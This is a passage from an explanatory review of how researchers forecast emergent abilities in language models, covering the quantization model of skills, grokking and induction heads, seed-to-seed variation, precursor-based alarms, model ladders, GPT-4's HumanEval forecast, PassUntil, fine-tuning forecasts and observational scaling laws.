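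In the simplest version, each token depends on one skill. Its loss is high until the model has that skill and low afterwards. Once a model has n skills, the loss it could still remove is proportional to the share of text that needs skill n + 1 or any later one. Adding up those shares gives roughly

L_n − L_∞ ∝ n^−α

where L_n is the loss after n skills and L_∞ is the floor. A power law in the frequency of skills thus becomes a power law in the loss.

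Suppose that α = 1, so the frequency of skill k is proportional to 1/k², and that each skill lowers the loss by 2 on the text that needs it.

| Skills learned | Share of text that needs a missing skill | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 0.78 |
| 10 | 5.8% | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.60% | 0.012 |
| 1,000 | 0.061% | 0.0012 |

The hundredth skill is needed for about one token in 16,000. When the model learns it, the loss on those tokens drops abruptly by 2, but the overall loss falls by only 0.00012. That is about 1% of the remaining loss above the floor, and too small to notice on a chart.

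To connect skills with scale, Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters and that a model must see some minimum number of examples to learn one. In the case above, the hundredth skill is a hundred times rarer than the tenth. Learning the first hundred skills therefore takes a hundred times as much text as learning the first ten, but only ten times as many parameters. If 1,000 examples are enough to learn a skill, the hundredth requires about 16 million tokens.

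Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. Their model also gives an order in which abilities would appear, which was missing from Steinhardt's principle that models will gain whatever abilities lower their loss. It implies that training on the same text again adds no rare skills. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses that point to explain why the benefit of a larger model depends on how much unique text is available.

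### How well the model fits

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on data they had built to fit it. Each input had 500 switches, only one of them on, followed by 100 binary digits. The switch that was on determined which three digits counted, and a small network had to output whether those digits contained an odd or even number of ones. The most common of the 500 subtasks appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. Networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, while the average loss followed a power law. The experiment proves that smooth scaling can arise this way, but not that it does so in language models.

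For language, Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, and recorded the loss on about 10 million individual tokens. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. Using terms from genetics, they call the first type monogenic, because it would depend on one skill, and the second polygenic. They concede that the sharp drops might be noise, since they had one training run per size, and that the assumption that skills are discrete is probably their riskiest. The theory is hard to refute until someone can count the skills independently, because it can explain any sharp curve by one skill and any smooth curve by many.

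"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" began to count these abilities by taking 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouping those for which training would adjust the model's parameters in similar ways. Many groups were coherent, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The measured scaling exponent of 0.083 implied that group sizes should fall off with an exponent of 1.08. The measured exponent was 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but is a weak test of it.

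The theory does worse on the relation between parameters and data. If loss falls with parameter count N as N^−α, the theory predicts that it falls with data at the smaller exponent α/(α + 1). The corrected Chinchilla fit has a parameter exponent of 0.348, which implies 0.258 for data, but the fitted value is 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports a similar failure for training time, where the theory usually underestimates the exponent. The paper proposes a "domino" model, in which learning one skill triggers learning of the next. This model makes the exponents for size and training time equal, which is closer to published results. However, both it and the original theory give an exponent of zero for size when the frequency of the kth most common skill is proportional to 1/k.

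A more basic obstacle for forecasters is that researchers can identify quanta only after training, and the quanta they find often match no skill a person would recognise (*What do Language Models Learn and When?*, 2026). Researchers could count how often numbered lists appear in web text, but nobody knows how to count the tokens that the ability to find security flaws would make easier to predict, or how many separate skills that ability contains.

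### Abilities that need several skills at once

When a task depends on several skills, the curve can be smoother or steeper depending on how they combine. If each skill lowers the loss on a token a little, as Michaud and colleagues suppose for most tokens, the loss falls in several small steps. If an answer is useless without every skill, no improvement appears until the model learns the last one.

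If each question on a test needs a few skills drawn at random from a list of 1,000, a model that has learned n of those skills can answer about (n/1000)^k of the questions that need k skills.

| Skills learned out of 1,000 | Questions needing one skill | Needing two | Needing four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 500 | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 800 | 80% | 64% | 41% |
| 950 | 95% | 90% | 81% |

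For one-skill questions, raising accuracy from 10% to 90% takes a ninefold increase in skills. For four-skill questions it takes a 1.7-fold increase, from about 562 skills to 974, so the rise comes later and is much steeper. Requiring more skills steepens the curve here because each skill is complete once the model has it. In the arithmetic example, longer answers did not steepen the curve on a logarithmic axis, because the chance of an error on each token shrank only gradually.

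*What do Language Models Learn and When?* cites a 2023 framework by Arora and Goyal in which a fall in loss implies improvement on both individual skills and combinations of them. The quantization model treats skills as independent, but Michaud and colleagues say that a hierarchy, in which some skills depend on others, might be more realistic. Evidence from language model checkpoints favours a hierarchy. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reports that models learn component tasks before the tasks composed of them. Frequency alone would then predict the wrong order, because a model may have to learn a rare skill before a common one that depends on it.

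### Grokking and hidden progress

Researchers have looked inside networks to find out what forms when they gain a skill. The oldest well-studied case is grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues described in 2022. They trained small transformers on part of a table of arithmetic on remainders and tested them on the rest. In their most dramatic example, the network fitted its training examples within 1,000 steps but did badly on new ones until close to a million steps, when it learned to solve those too.

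In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues, Steinhardt among them, worked out what one such network was doing. It added numbers on a circle of 113, where counting past 112 starts again at 0. The finished network converted each number into an angle and added the numbers by combining rotations. Training had three stages:

1. The network memorised the training examples.
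2. The rotation method grew steadily alongside the memorised answers, while accuracy on new examples stayed low.
3. Training, which also penalised large parameters, stripped out the memorised answers, and accuracy on new examples leapt.

Nanda and colleagues could see the middle stage because they knew which part of the output came from the rotations. Removing that part worsened results on the training examples long before accuracy on new examples rose, so the network was already relying on the method. The jump in accuracy therefore marked the end of a gradual process. But they identified that part by studying a fully trained network, so someone watching the first run of its kind would not have known what to remove.

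Language models are mostly trained on each piece of text only once or a few times, so they have less opportunity to memorise first and generalise later. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) studied networks trained without repeating any example. Their results on training and test examples were poor at first, then improved suddenly at the same time. Before that, the networks had gradually built up internal features that did not yet affect the score, so hidden progress does not require memorisation.

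### Induction heads

A transformer has many attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and brings in information from those with the most weight, and these weights are its attention pattern. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2022 how two types of head together continue a repeated sequence. Suppose a text contains A B C and later A B again:

1. A previous-token head, in an early layer, marks each position with the token just before it. The position of C now carries the information "preceded by B".
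2. An induction head, in a later layer, starts from the current token B and looks for an earlier position preceded by B. It finds C.
3. The induction head raises the probability that C comes next.

This works for any tokens, including strings that never appeared in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts that early checkpoints in Olsson and colleagues' study predicted from token frequencies, and the earlier occurrence did not improve their predictions. Induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Over the same period, the models became much better at using their context, while the overall training loss showed only a small bump.

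Induction heads could form in the same window as the improvement without causing it. Disabling an induction head in the finished model shows that the model now depends on it, but not that its formation produced the improvement. To test the role of formation, Olsson and colleagues altered the network so that a head could compare its current token with the predecessors of earlier tokens without help from another layer. The improvement then came earlier, and it also appeared in one-layer models, which otherwise never showed it.

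*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) examined three models with about a billion parameters and found that most of the attention heads in the final circuit were already identifiable after 0.3–2% of training. It studied only one training run per model, so it doesn't show whether other runs would give the same result.

### Learning where to look

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, extended this work to more abilities and many more runs. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each size had ten training runs with different seeds and checkpoints saved throughout training. They gave each model a short text and counted an ability as present if the model gave the correct next token the highest probability. The tasks included repeating a string of digits, continuing a numbered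 list, and working out which of two named people receives something.

Some of the smallest models never learned to repeat the string, but all ten runs with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though runs of the same size learned it at very different times. In each successful run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Probability is a continuous measure, so exact-match scoring did not create these jumps. But neighbouring checkpoints were mostly 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart, so a change that took several hundred steps would look instantaneous.

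The heads' attention patterns changed in the same interval. Heads that had spread their weight almost evenly began to concentrate on the previous token or on the token to copy. To test whether the model had lacked these patterns, Baherwani and colleagues recorded them in the first checkpoint that had the ability. They then ran the same text through the checkpoint before it, forcing one head at a time to use its later pattern. Forcing the 16 most influential heads together recovered most of the later performance. The earlier checkpoint could therefore already use the right information once its heads attended to it.

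They picked those 16 heads for their effect on the same text, which makes success more likely. The model used partly different heads for other texts in the same task. In the largest model, two copying texts shared an average of 23% of their influential heads, compared with 5% by chance. The model also learned to solve texts of the same type at different times during training. The score on a test with hundreds of questions can therefore rise gradually even if the model learns to answer each question abruptly.

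Language has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also built tasks that have one. In one task, a model saw 16 binary digits and had to produce 16 more, each of which depended on three of the originals. The overall loss fell in a series of drops. In one drop that they examined closely, two attention heads had just started attending to the right three digits for a single output. When the researchers biased the heads towards the right digits from the start, the model learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once. Without that help, lengthening the input could stop models from learning an otherwise easy task. On a task with a simple local rule, models made no progress in 10,000 steps when the input was made up of blocks of 512 cells, though the rule was the same as for blocks of 4.

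More attention heads helped on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues think each head searches for the pattern independently, so scale helps partly by adding chances to find it. If each head had a 5% chance of success, a model with 8 heads would find the pattern 34% of the time and one with 32 heads 81% of the time. But adding layers made the 16-digit task harder, and models with 8 or 12 layers failed where a one-layer model succeeded. A different type of network, MLP-Mixer, learned that task about ten times faster than a transformer. The size at which an ability appears therefore depends on the model's design.

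### What one run per size can hide

If finding a pattern is partly luck, two models that differ only in their random seed can end up with different abilities. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, copies of a small model split into a group that could add numbers longer than those in training and a group that could not. To measure how this split changes with model size, the researchers trained 200 copies at each size on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At a certain size, the most common score jumped from low to high. Over the same sizes, the share of copies that scored above 20% rose gradually, except for a sudden increase between two and three layers.

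That exception shows that there are two thresholds, which a chart with one run per size would merge. The first is the minimum capacity a model needs for any copy to succeed. On a similar counting task, every one-layer copy failed on longer sequences, however wide it was. The second is the size at which the typical copy succeeds, which may be considerably larger than the size at which some copies first do.

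Suppose a small training run has a 20% chance of producing an ability and a large run has a 90% chance. A developer who trains one model of each size may find the ability in both models, only the large one, only the small one, or neither.

| Small run | Large run | Chance | What the pair would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | 72% | The ability appears between the two sizes |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 18% | The small size is already enough |
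| Fails | Fails | 8% | Even the large size is not enough |
| Succeeds | Fails | 2% | Growth destroys the ability |

Most developers would report that the ability appears at the larger size, and about one in four would report something else. None of them would see that the chance of having the ability rose from 20% to 90%. A claim that an ability appears at a certain scale should therefore include a probability, for example by giving the size at which half of all runs succeed.

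Several small runs can also give earlier notice than one. If the true success rate is 20%, ten small runs have an 89% chance of producing at least one success, which would prove that the ability is possible at the small size. Ten runs still give only a rough estimate of the rate, since two successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

Dozens of full training runs of a large language model would be too expensive, so the same researchers approximated them with two Qwen2.5 models, which have 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights in the last layer with random numbers and continued training on news text mixed with training questions from the MMLU exam. When exam questions made up 10% of the mix, 80 randomly restarted copies of the smaller model split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it did not produce valid answers,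 and the other scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. Almost every copy failed with 5% exam questions, and none failed with more than 20%. The larger model had no failing group at 10%.

The 80 copies still split into two groups when the researchers measured loss on the exam instead of accuracy, but their ordinary training losses formed a single smooth hump. This is weaker evidence than separate training runs would give, because all the copies shared most of their original parameters. The failing group also had more trouble with the answer format than with the knowledge being tested, so the experiment may be of little use for understanding harder abilities.

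Larger models did not always perform better. In another experiment, 80 copies learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules. The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, and the wrong one moves whichever auxiliary comes first. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the wrong rule produces a question that begins with "Doesn't" instead of "Does". Three-layer copies mostly scored around 70% on sentences that tell the rules apart. Most six-layer copies scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently.

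Average accuracy can even fall as models grow. On the counting task, it dropped and then recovered as the researchers widened the network. The drop came entirely from a lower chance that a copy would succeed, since the accuracy of the successful copies rose throughout. The same effect may explain why language models get worse at some tasks before they get better as they grow, though nobody has trained enough large models to check.

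### Forecasting from an internal precursor

Random variation between seeds limits how precisely anyone can predict before training when an ability will form, but measurements taken during a run may help predict its timing. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this with induction, the ability to copy repeated sequences. An earlier formula by Tatsuya Aoyama and Ethan Wilcox uses the training settings and the statistics of the text to predict when induction heads form, so it gives the same answer for every run with the same settings. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with identical settings and different seeds. They learned to copy repeated sequences at different points between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

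Howe's precursor was the previous-token head, which an induction head depends on. An alarm went off when the score for such a head passed a fixed level. The alarms went off in almost the same order as the runs acquired induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match). The median warning was 975 steps, or about 15% of the time taken to acquire induction. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median warning was 50 steps, so it mostly detected a change already in progress.

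Howe calibrated the forecast on half of the runs and tested it on the others. Intervals 300 steps wide contained the event in all 15 test runs. Without the alarm, a forecast based only on the range for the whole group would have needed an interval of 1,750 steps. Howe then applied the rule to new runs without further changes, and it was right in 10 out of 10 with a wider network and sparser repetition, and in 9 out of 10 with a different language.

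A forecaster also needs to know how often the alarm goes off when no new ability follows, which tests of early-warning signals on known collapses could not show. Howe therefore trained models that could not acquire induction, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. In the original language, the alarm never went off in these models. Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful even without induction. Previous-token heads now formed whether or not the model could acquire induction, and the alarm went off in all 10 runs where it could not.

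The repaired alarm required a second sign at the same moment, an early improvement in copying. Designing this repair required knowing why the precursor had formed without the ability. The combined alarm did not go off in those ten runs, ranked ten successful runs in perfect order and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps. Across both languages, correctly built alarms produced no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%.

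The fixed warning time also failed, because halving either the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) or the number of examples per step made the gap between alarm and event about 2.3 times as long. Over 80 runs, Howe found that the ratio of the event's step to the alarm's step was steadier. The event typically came at 1.19 times the step of the alarm, and it fell between 1.11 and 1.36 times that step in all five successful runs at a new learning rate. This rule works across more training settings but is much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, it gives an interval from about 6,100 to 7,500, which is nearly as wide as the whole range of the original 30 runs.

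Public models offer only partial confirmation. In Pythia and in two generations of OLMo, an open model family from the institute AllenAI, the precursor formed before the ability. But in all five Pythia models that Howe examined, copying appeared between the same two checkpoints, at about 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens. Checkpoints this far apart cannot test a forecast for each run, even with the ten seeds per size that Baherwani and colleagues used. Howe also found that the 70-million-parameter Pythia model later lost much of its induction score, so an ability may not last once it appears.

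A warning sign that works without knowledge of the mechanism would be more useful. Howe tried one on grokking, based on general statistics of the network's internal activity. It seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but in a confirmation test it raised false alarms and turned out to respond largely to the researcher's own changes to training. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) reports a more promising general measure in a small reinforcement learning task, where an agent learned to reach a piece of cheese on a grid. The agent improved in abrupt stages, from drifting up and left to heading straight for the cheese. A measure of the complexity of its solution rose at each stage, even when calculated only from positions where the old and new behaviour did equally well. The measure detected these changes as they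 happened, but did not predict them.

Howe's successful forecasts were of one named ability with a known mechanism, in two-layer models trained on artificial languages. For most abilities that worry developers, nobody has identified a precursor. A developer with a single large run also has no group of identical runs to calibrate the forecast and no blocked runs to measure false alarms. The warning would also come late. If the same ratio held for an ability that formed at the very end of a training run, the developer would already have used about 84% of the computation when the alarm came.

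## Predicting a large model's task score from smaller models

Howe's alarms go off when most of a training run is already over. A developer deciding whether to start the run has to forecast from existing models, which are usually much smaller. Small models often score zero on a test, which leaves no trend to extrapolate. Most forecasting methods therefore try to get more information from small models than their ordinary scores provide.

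### From loss to task score

A common method first predicts a loss and then converts it into a task score. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used it to forecast two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters and about 4 trillion training tokens, the other with 13 billion and 5 trillion. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models with the same general design and the same mix of text. The ladder had four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and four runs at each size, with 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. All 16 runs together took 1.3% of the computation that the 13-billion-parameter model needed. The forecast then has three steps:

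1. Measure each small model's task loss, which is its loss on the right answers to the test questions.
2. Fit the task loss with a formula of the Chinchilla type, and extrapolate it to the size and data of the large model.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve to the small models' accuracy against their task loss, using checkpoints from throughout training, and read off the accuracy at the predicted loss.

The curve is S-shaped because weak models guess and strong ones approach 100%. For the exam MMLU, the two fitted formulas are

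L = 0.45 + 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24

accuracy = 1 − 0.74/(1 + e^(−4.83(L − 0.62)))

| Parameters | Tokens | Parameter term | Data term | Task loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 million | 3.8 billion | 0.47 | 0.50 | 1.43 | 27% |
| 1.3 billion | 256 billion | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.94 | 39% |
| 6.9 billion | 3.95 trillion | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 52% |
| 13.2 billion | 5 trillion | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 54% |

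The first two rows are the smallest and largest runs in the ladder, and the last two are the forecasts. The 6.9-billion-parameter model scored about 49%, and Bhagia and colleagues' forecast was within 0.6 points of that. The table's forecast is further off because it uses their published constants, which are rounded. An exponent of 0.226 instead of 0.23 in the parameter term would lower the forecast from 51.5% to 50.0%.

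The forecasts for both models were within about two points on four of the eight tests, including MMLU, and the average error over all eight was about four points. The largest errors were on ARC-Challenge, the science exam on which Schaeffer and colleagues had followed individual questions. Both models scored 10 or 11 points higher on it than predicted. For a later model with 32 billion parameters, the same ladder's forecasts were still within three points on three tests, but the errors were larger overall.

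A forecaster can get some idea of a forecast's error beforehand from how much the small models' results fluctuate between neighbouring checkpoints. These fluctuations correlated strongly (0.82) with the error of the last step, but they were a poorer guide to the error of the final forecast. Loss fluctuated more on CommonsenseQA than on ARC-Challenge, yet the CommonsenseQA forecast for the 7-billion-parameter model missed by only 3 points.

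Task loss ignores the wrong options, whose probabilities also affect a multiple-choice score. Bhagia and colleagues therefore tried a loss that includes them. It predicted accuracy better in the last step, but the final error on MMLU grew from less than one point to 9 or 10 points. The new loss varied so little that tiny errors in predicting it led to large errors in predicted accuracy. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, a loss of 0.69 corresponded to guessing and a loss of 0.65 to 83% accuracy.

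Researchers disagree about whether it helps to predict loss first and then accuracy from loss. When Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy directly from model size and data, the average error rose above 30 points. But *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted both kinds of law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and tested them on larger ones, and the direct laws consistently did better. In one case they did so even though the two-step curve fitted the small models more closely. According to the paper, the second step magnifies the errors of the first. In Bhagia and colleagues' formulas for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending to a story, an error of 0.02 in the loss can change the predicted accuracy by almost five points. Their direct formula may have done so badly because it had seven constants to fit from only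 16 finished models.

### A jump that the small models did not show

In all these forecasts, the researchers compared the model's loss on each answer and counted the answer with the lowest loss as its choice. Multiple-choice tests more often list all the options in the prompt and have the model answer with a letter. Small models score at chance in this format, so the ladder had no trend to fit.

The large models learned to answer by letter during training. Bhagia and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter model stayed at chance until around step 70,000, then improved rapidly on every test at once. The 13-billion-parameter model did the same at around step 20,000. By those points, each model had used roughly 1.2 or 1.3 × 10²² operations, six or seven times as many as the largest run in the ladder. Two models are too few to show that computation sets the threshold, but the simultaneous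 improvement across tests suggests that they all required a single skill, such as matching an answer to its letter.

Forecasts of the final letter scores worked only when they used checkpoints of the large models themselves, taken after the rapid improvement. This meant waiting until about half of one training run and a quarter of the other were complete. The forecasts for MMLU were then within half a point, but the method could not predict the ability before it appeared.

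### The GPT-4 forecasts

The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after training began, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Before training ended, it also registered predictions of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems marked automatically by running the answers. It based these predictions on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation.

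The researchers left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. Within a group, they fitted

−(average of log pass rate) = αC^−k

where C is the training computation and the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. They published the chart for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. They report that the other groups came out almost as well, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

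The GPT-4 Technical Report predicted the average logarithm of the model's pass rate on HumanEval problems, rather than the average pass rate that people usually quote. If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its average pass rate is 50%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to 30%. Rare successes count for much more in the logarithmic average, which makes it useful for spotting early progress. But an accurate forecast of one average doesn't automatically give the other.

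The formula requires a pass rate above zero, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. The forecast was therefore about an ability that the small models already had to a slight degree. It excluded the hardest problems, where a new ability was most likely to appear. Outsiders also cannot repeat the forecast, because the report does not give GPT-4's size or training computation.

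The same report describes a test on which a forecast from smaller models would have been wrong. In Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds at the time. Good bets win and bad bets lose in the prompt's worked examples, but in the final question a good bet loses or a bad one wins. Larger models did worse on the task, which is why it was among the winners of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find such tasks. GPT-4 reversed the trend. A power law or a single S-shaped curve moves in only one direction, so anyone who had fitted one to the earlier models' scores would have predicted an even lower score for GPT-4.

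### Counting rare successes

OpenAI did not publish its procedure for estimating low pass rates. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) published their own, PassUntil, in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. The model keeps attempting a question until it has succeeded a set number of times, usually once or twice, or has made 100,000 attempts. If it needed K attempts for r successes, its estimated success rate is r/K. PassUntil may show that a model that scores zero on an ordinary test succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, and a slightly larger model once in 5,000.

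To extrapolate, Hu and colleagues assume that the success rate is e^(−cN^−α), where N is the number of parameters and c and α are fitted constants. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the same form in their argument about exact matching. Suppose one model succeeds 0.01% of the time and a model ten times larger succeeds 0.1% of the time. The formula gives the forecasts in the first row below. The second row gives the forecasts if the larger model's measured rate is 0.2% instead.

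| | Smallest model (measured) | 10 times larger (measured) | 100 times | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 5% |
| Second case | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 5.9% | 15% |

A twofold difference in one tiny success rate almost triples the forecast for the largest models. Since an estimate based on one or two successes can easily be wrong by a factor of two, the method needs many questions as well as many attempts.

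Hu and colleagues tested the method on two series of models, trained on different text. In each series, they used models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the success rate of one with 2.4 billion. For the first series, the forecast on HumanEval was 5.987% and the actual rate was 5.990%. This result, the most accurate of the four, appears in the paper's abstract. For the second series, the forecasts were off by 3% of the true rate on HumanEval, 2% on questions about dates and 19% on naming films from emojis.

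To predict scores this accurately, they mostly had to fit a separate curve to each question and use the loss on the right answer for questions that small models never solved. A single curve for the whole test overestimated HumanEval scores by 9% and 21%. They also extrapolated only a short distance, since the target model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit and used about 2.6 times the computation.

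PassUntil does not work if a model can succeed by guessing. On a question with four options, random guessing succeeds after four attempts on average, which hides any slight improvement in the model. The method also requires an easy way to check each answer, so it suits programming much better than legal advice.

The formula failed on eight tests of learning unusual patterns from examples in the prompt. On five, success rates rose faster than the formula allows, which Hu and colleagues call accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, so there were too few points to judge. Each test had only 20 questions, so the shapes of the curves are uncertain.

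The fact that a task needs several steps cannot explain the acceleration. Hu and colleagues prove that if each step follows the formula, the whole task improves more slowly than the formula as models grow, because the hardest step increasingly limits it. They suggest instead that a model contains two or more mechanisms for the task, and that one which improves faster with size overtakes the other. This resembles Steinhardt's principle that complex heuristics replace simple ones. A two-mechanism curve fit the results better, but they fitted it after seeing the results, and a more flexible curve nearly always fits better. If they are right, the early part of a curve describes only the mechanism that is ahead at the time, so no amount of sampling would reveal when another will take over.

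### Fine-tuning small models

Instead of looking for faint traces of an ability, one can train a small model on the task and see how much help it needs. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning on solved examples makes an ability appear in weaker models, and that more examples move the threshold further down. They turned this into a forecast:

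1. Take checkpoints of a small model from different points in pretraining, and fine-tune copies of each on different numbers of examples.
2. For each number of examples F, find the pretraining loss E at which accuracy starts to rise.
3. Fit the relation E = k(log F)^α + C, and extend it down to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains.

The result is the loss at which the ability should appear without fine-tuning. In practice, a single fit covers the last two steps. Expressing the threshold as a loss assumes that models with equal loss are about equally capable.

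Snell and colleagues used the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model to make the forecasts and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models to check them. On all four tests, the predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true value. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early the forecast would have worked. On MMLU, it still succeeded when the first model with the ability used 4.3 times as much computation as the best model in the fit. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K (school maths problems), 2.3 for CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA.

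These multiples depend on counting any forecast within 0.1 as a success, which is generous. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, raising computation fivefold from 10²² operations lowers the loss by only about 0.08. That formula comes from other models, but it suggests that the permitted error was about as large as the drop in loss over which the forecasts were made. Many of the forecasts from the full set of checkpoints were much closer than 0.1, so the method is probably more accurate than the criterion requires. The GSM8K forecasts also failed at one intermediate cut-off, between two that succeeded.

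Even at face value, a factor of four is a short distance, equivalent to doubling both the parameters and the training text. Snell and colleagues contrast it with OpenAI's factor of 1,000, but OpenAI extended a curve that was already rising, while the ordinary scores in Snell and colleagues' fits were still close to chance.

Snell and colleagues also tried a harder case, for which nobody knew the answer. Meta's three Llama 2 models almost always failed on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16%. They used fine-tuned copies of these models to predict that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this prediction because it applies to a larger model trained on the same data.

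Snell and colleagues do not know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may bring out an ability that is already present, or it may speed up the formation of a new one. This matters for forecasting because a few hundred examples could be enough to bring out a single skill but not to build an ability that combines many skills. They mention AI agents as a case where the method may fail for this reason.

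### Separating easy and hard questions

Wu and Lo found that easy and hard questions can cancel out, and used this to develop a forecasting method called Slice-and-Sandwich. One of the hard questions in MMLU asks where heat does not flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave the right answer an average probability of 18%, and gave 29% to the option that would have been right without the word "doesn't". A model that gets better at physics but still overlooks the negation will do worse on this question, until it learns to notice the negation too.

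The method uses only models smaller than the size at which accuracy starts to rise sharply. It ranks the questions by the probability these models give to the right option and divides them into easy, medium and hard groups. It then fits one polynomial, a curve that can change direction, to the results of the easy group and another to those of the hard group. The forecast for the whole test is the average of the two curves, converted into accuracy. Wu and Lo report that this captured the sharp rise well on three tests with data from 56 models. The standard alternative is to fit an S-shaped curve directly to accuracy, but scores provide little information for the fit while accuracy is flat.

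However, extrapolating with polynomials is risky. Suppose a group scores −0.60, −0.65 and −0.60 at three sizes, each ten times the last, on a scale where 0 is perfect. The simplest polynomial through these points predicts −0.45 at the next size, −0.20 at the one after and then +0.15, which is impossible. If the third score had been −0.62, the first two forecasts would have been −0.51 and −0.32. An error of 0.02 in one measurement becomes 0.06 in the first forecast and 0.12 in the second. Results from dozens of models reduce the error in each measurement, but it still grows with each step of extrapolation.

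Wu and Lo also used the whole accuracy curve, including the rise, to locate each threshold, and they chose which models to fit based on that threshold. Someone forecasting in advance would not know whether the latest models were just below the threshold or far below it, so this test was easier than a real forecast. The method is still valuable because it shows that a flat score can contain evidence of a coming rise.

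### Laws fitted across public models

Few researchers can afford to train a ladder of models, but anyone can test the models that others have published. The obstacle is that equal computation produces unequal models, because developers differ in their data and methods. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, got round this by replacing computation with a measure of general ability:

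1. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard tests.
2. They reduced each model's eight scores to three numbers, chosen to preserve as much of the variation between models as possible. The three numbers captured about 97% of it. The first, roughly an average of all the tests, captured nearly 80%.
3. They fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts the score on another test from these three numbers, using weaker models, and applied it to stronger ones.

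The weaker group had 47 models, none trained with more computation than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and the stronger group had 30. Ruan and colleagues chose four tasks from Wei and colleagues' catalogue of emergent abilities: subtraction, multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Their forecasts were much more accurate than forecasts based on training computation. With so many models, the apparent jumps also turned into steep but smooth curves.

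For the two arithmetic tasks, they had to lower the computation limit to a quarter of its original value, because many models below the original limit were already close to perfect. Small models could now do arithmetic that had seemed to require very large ones two years earlier, in 2022. Such changes affect a law based on general ability less than one based on computation, because better training also raises the general scores.

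In May 2024 Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas so that others could test them on future models. By September they had tested them on 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and the forecasts on the emergent tasks remained accurate. They separately used the results of weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would act as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps. Programming ability was a major factor in that prediction.

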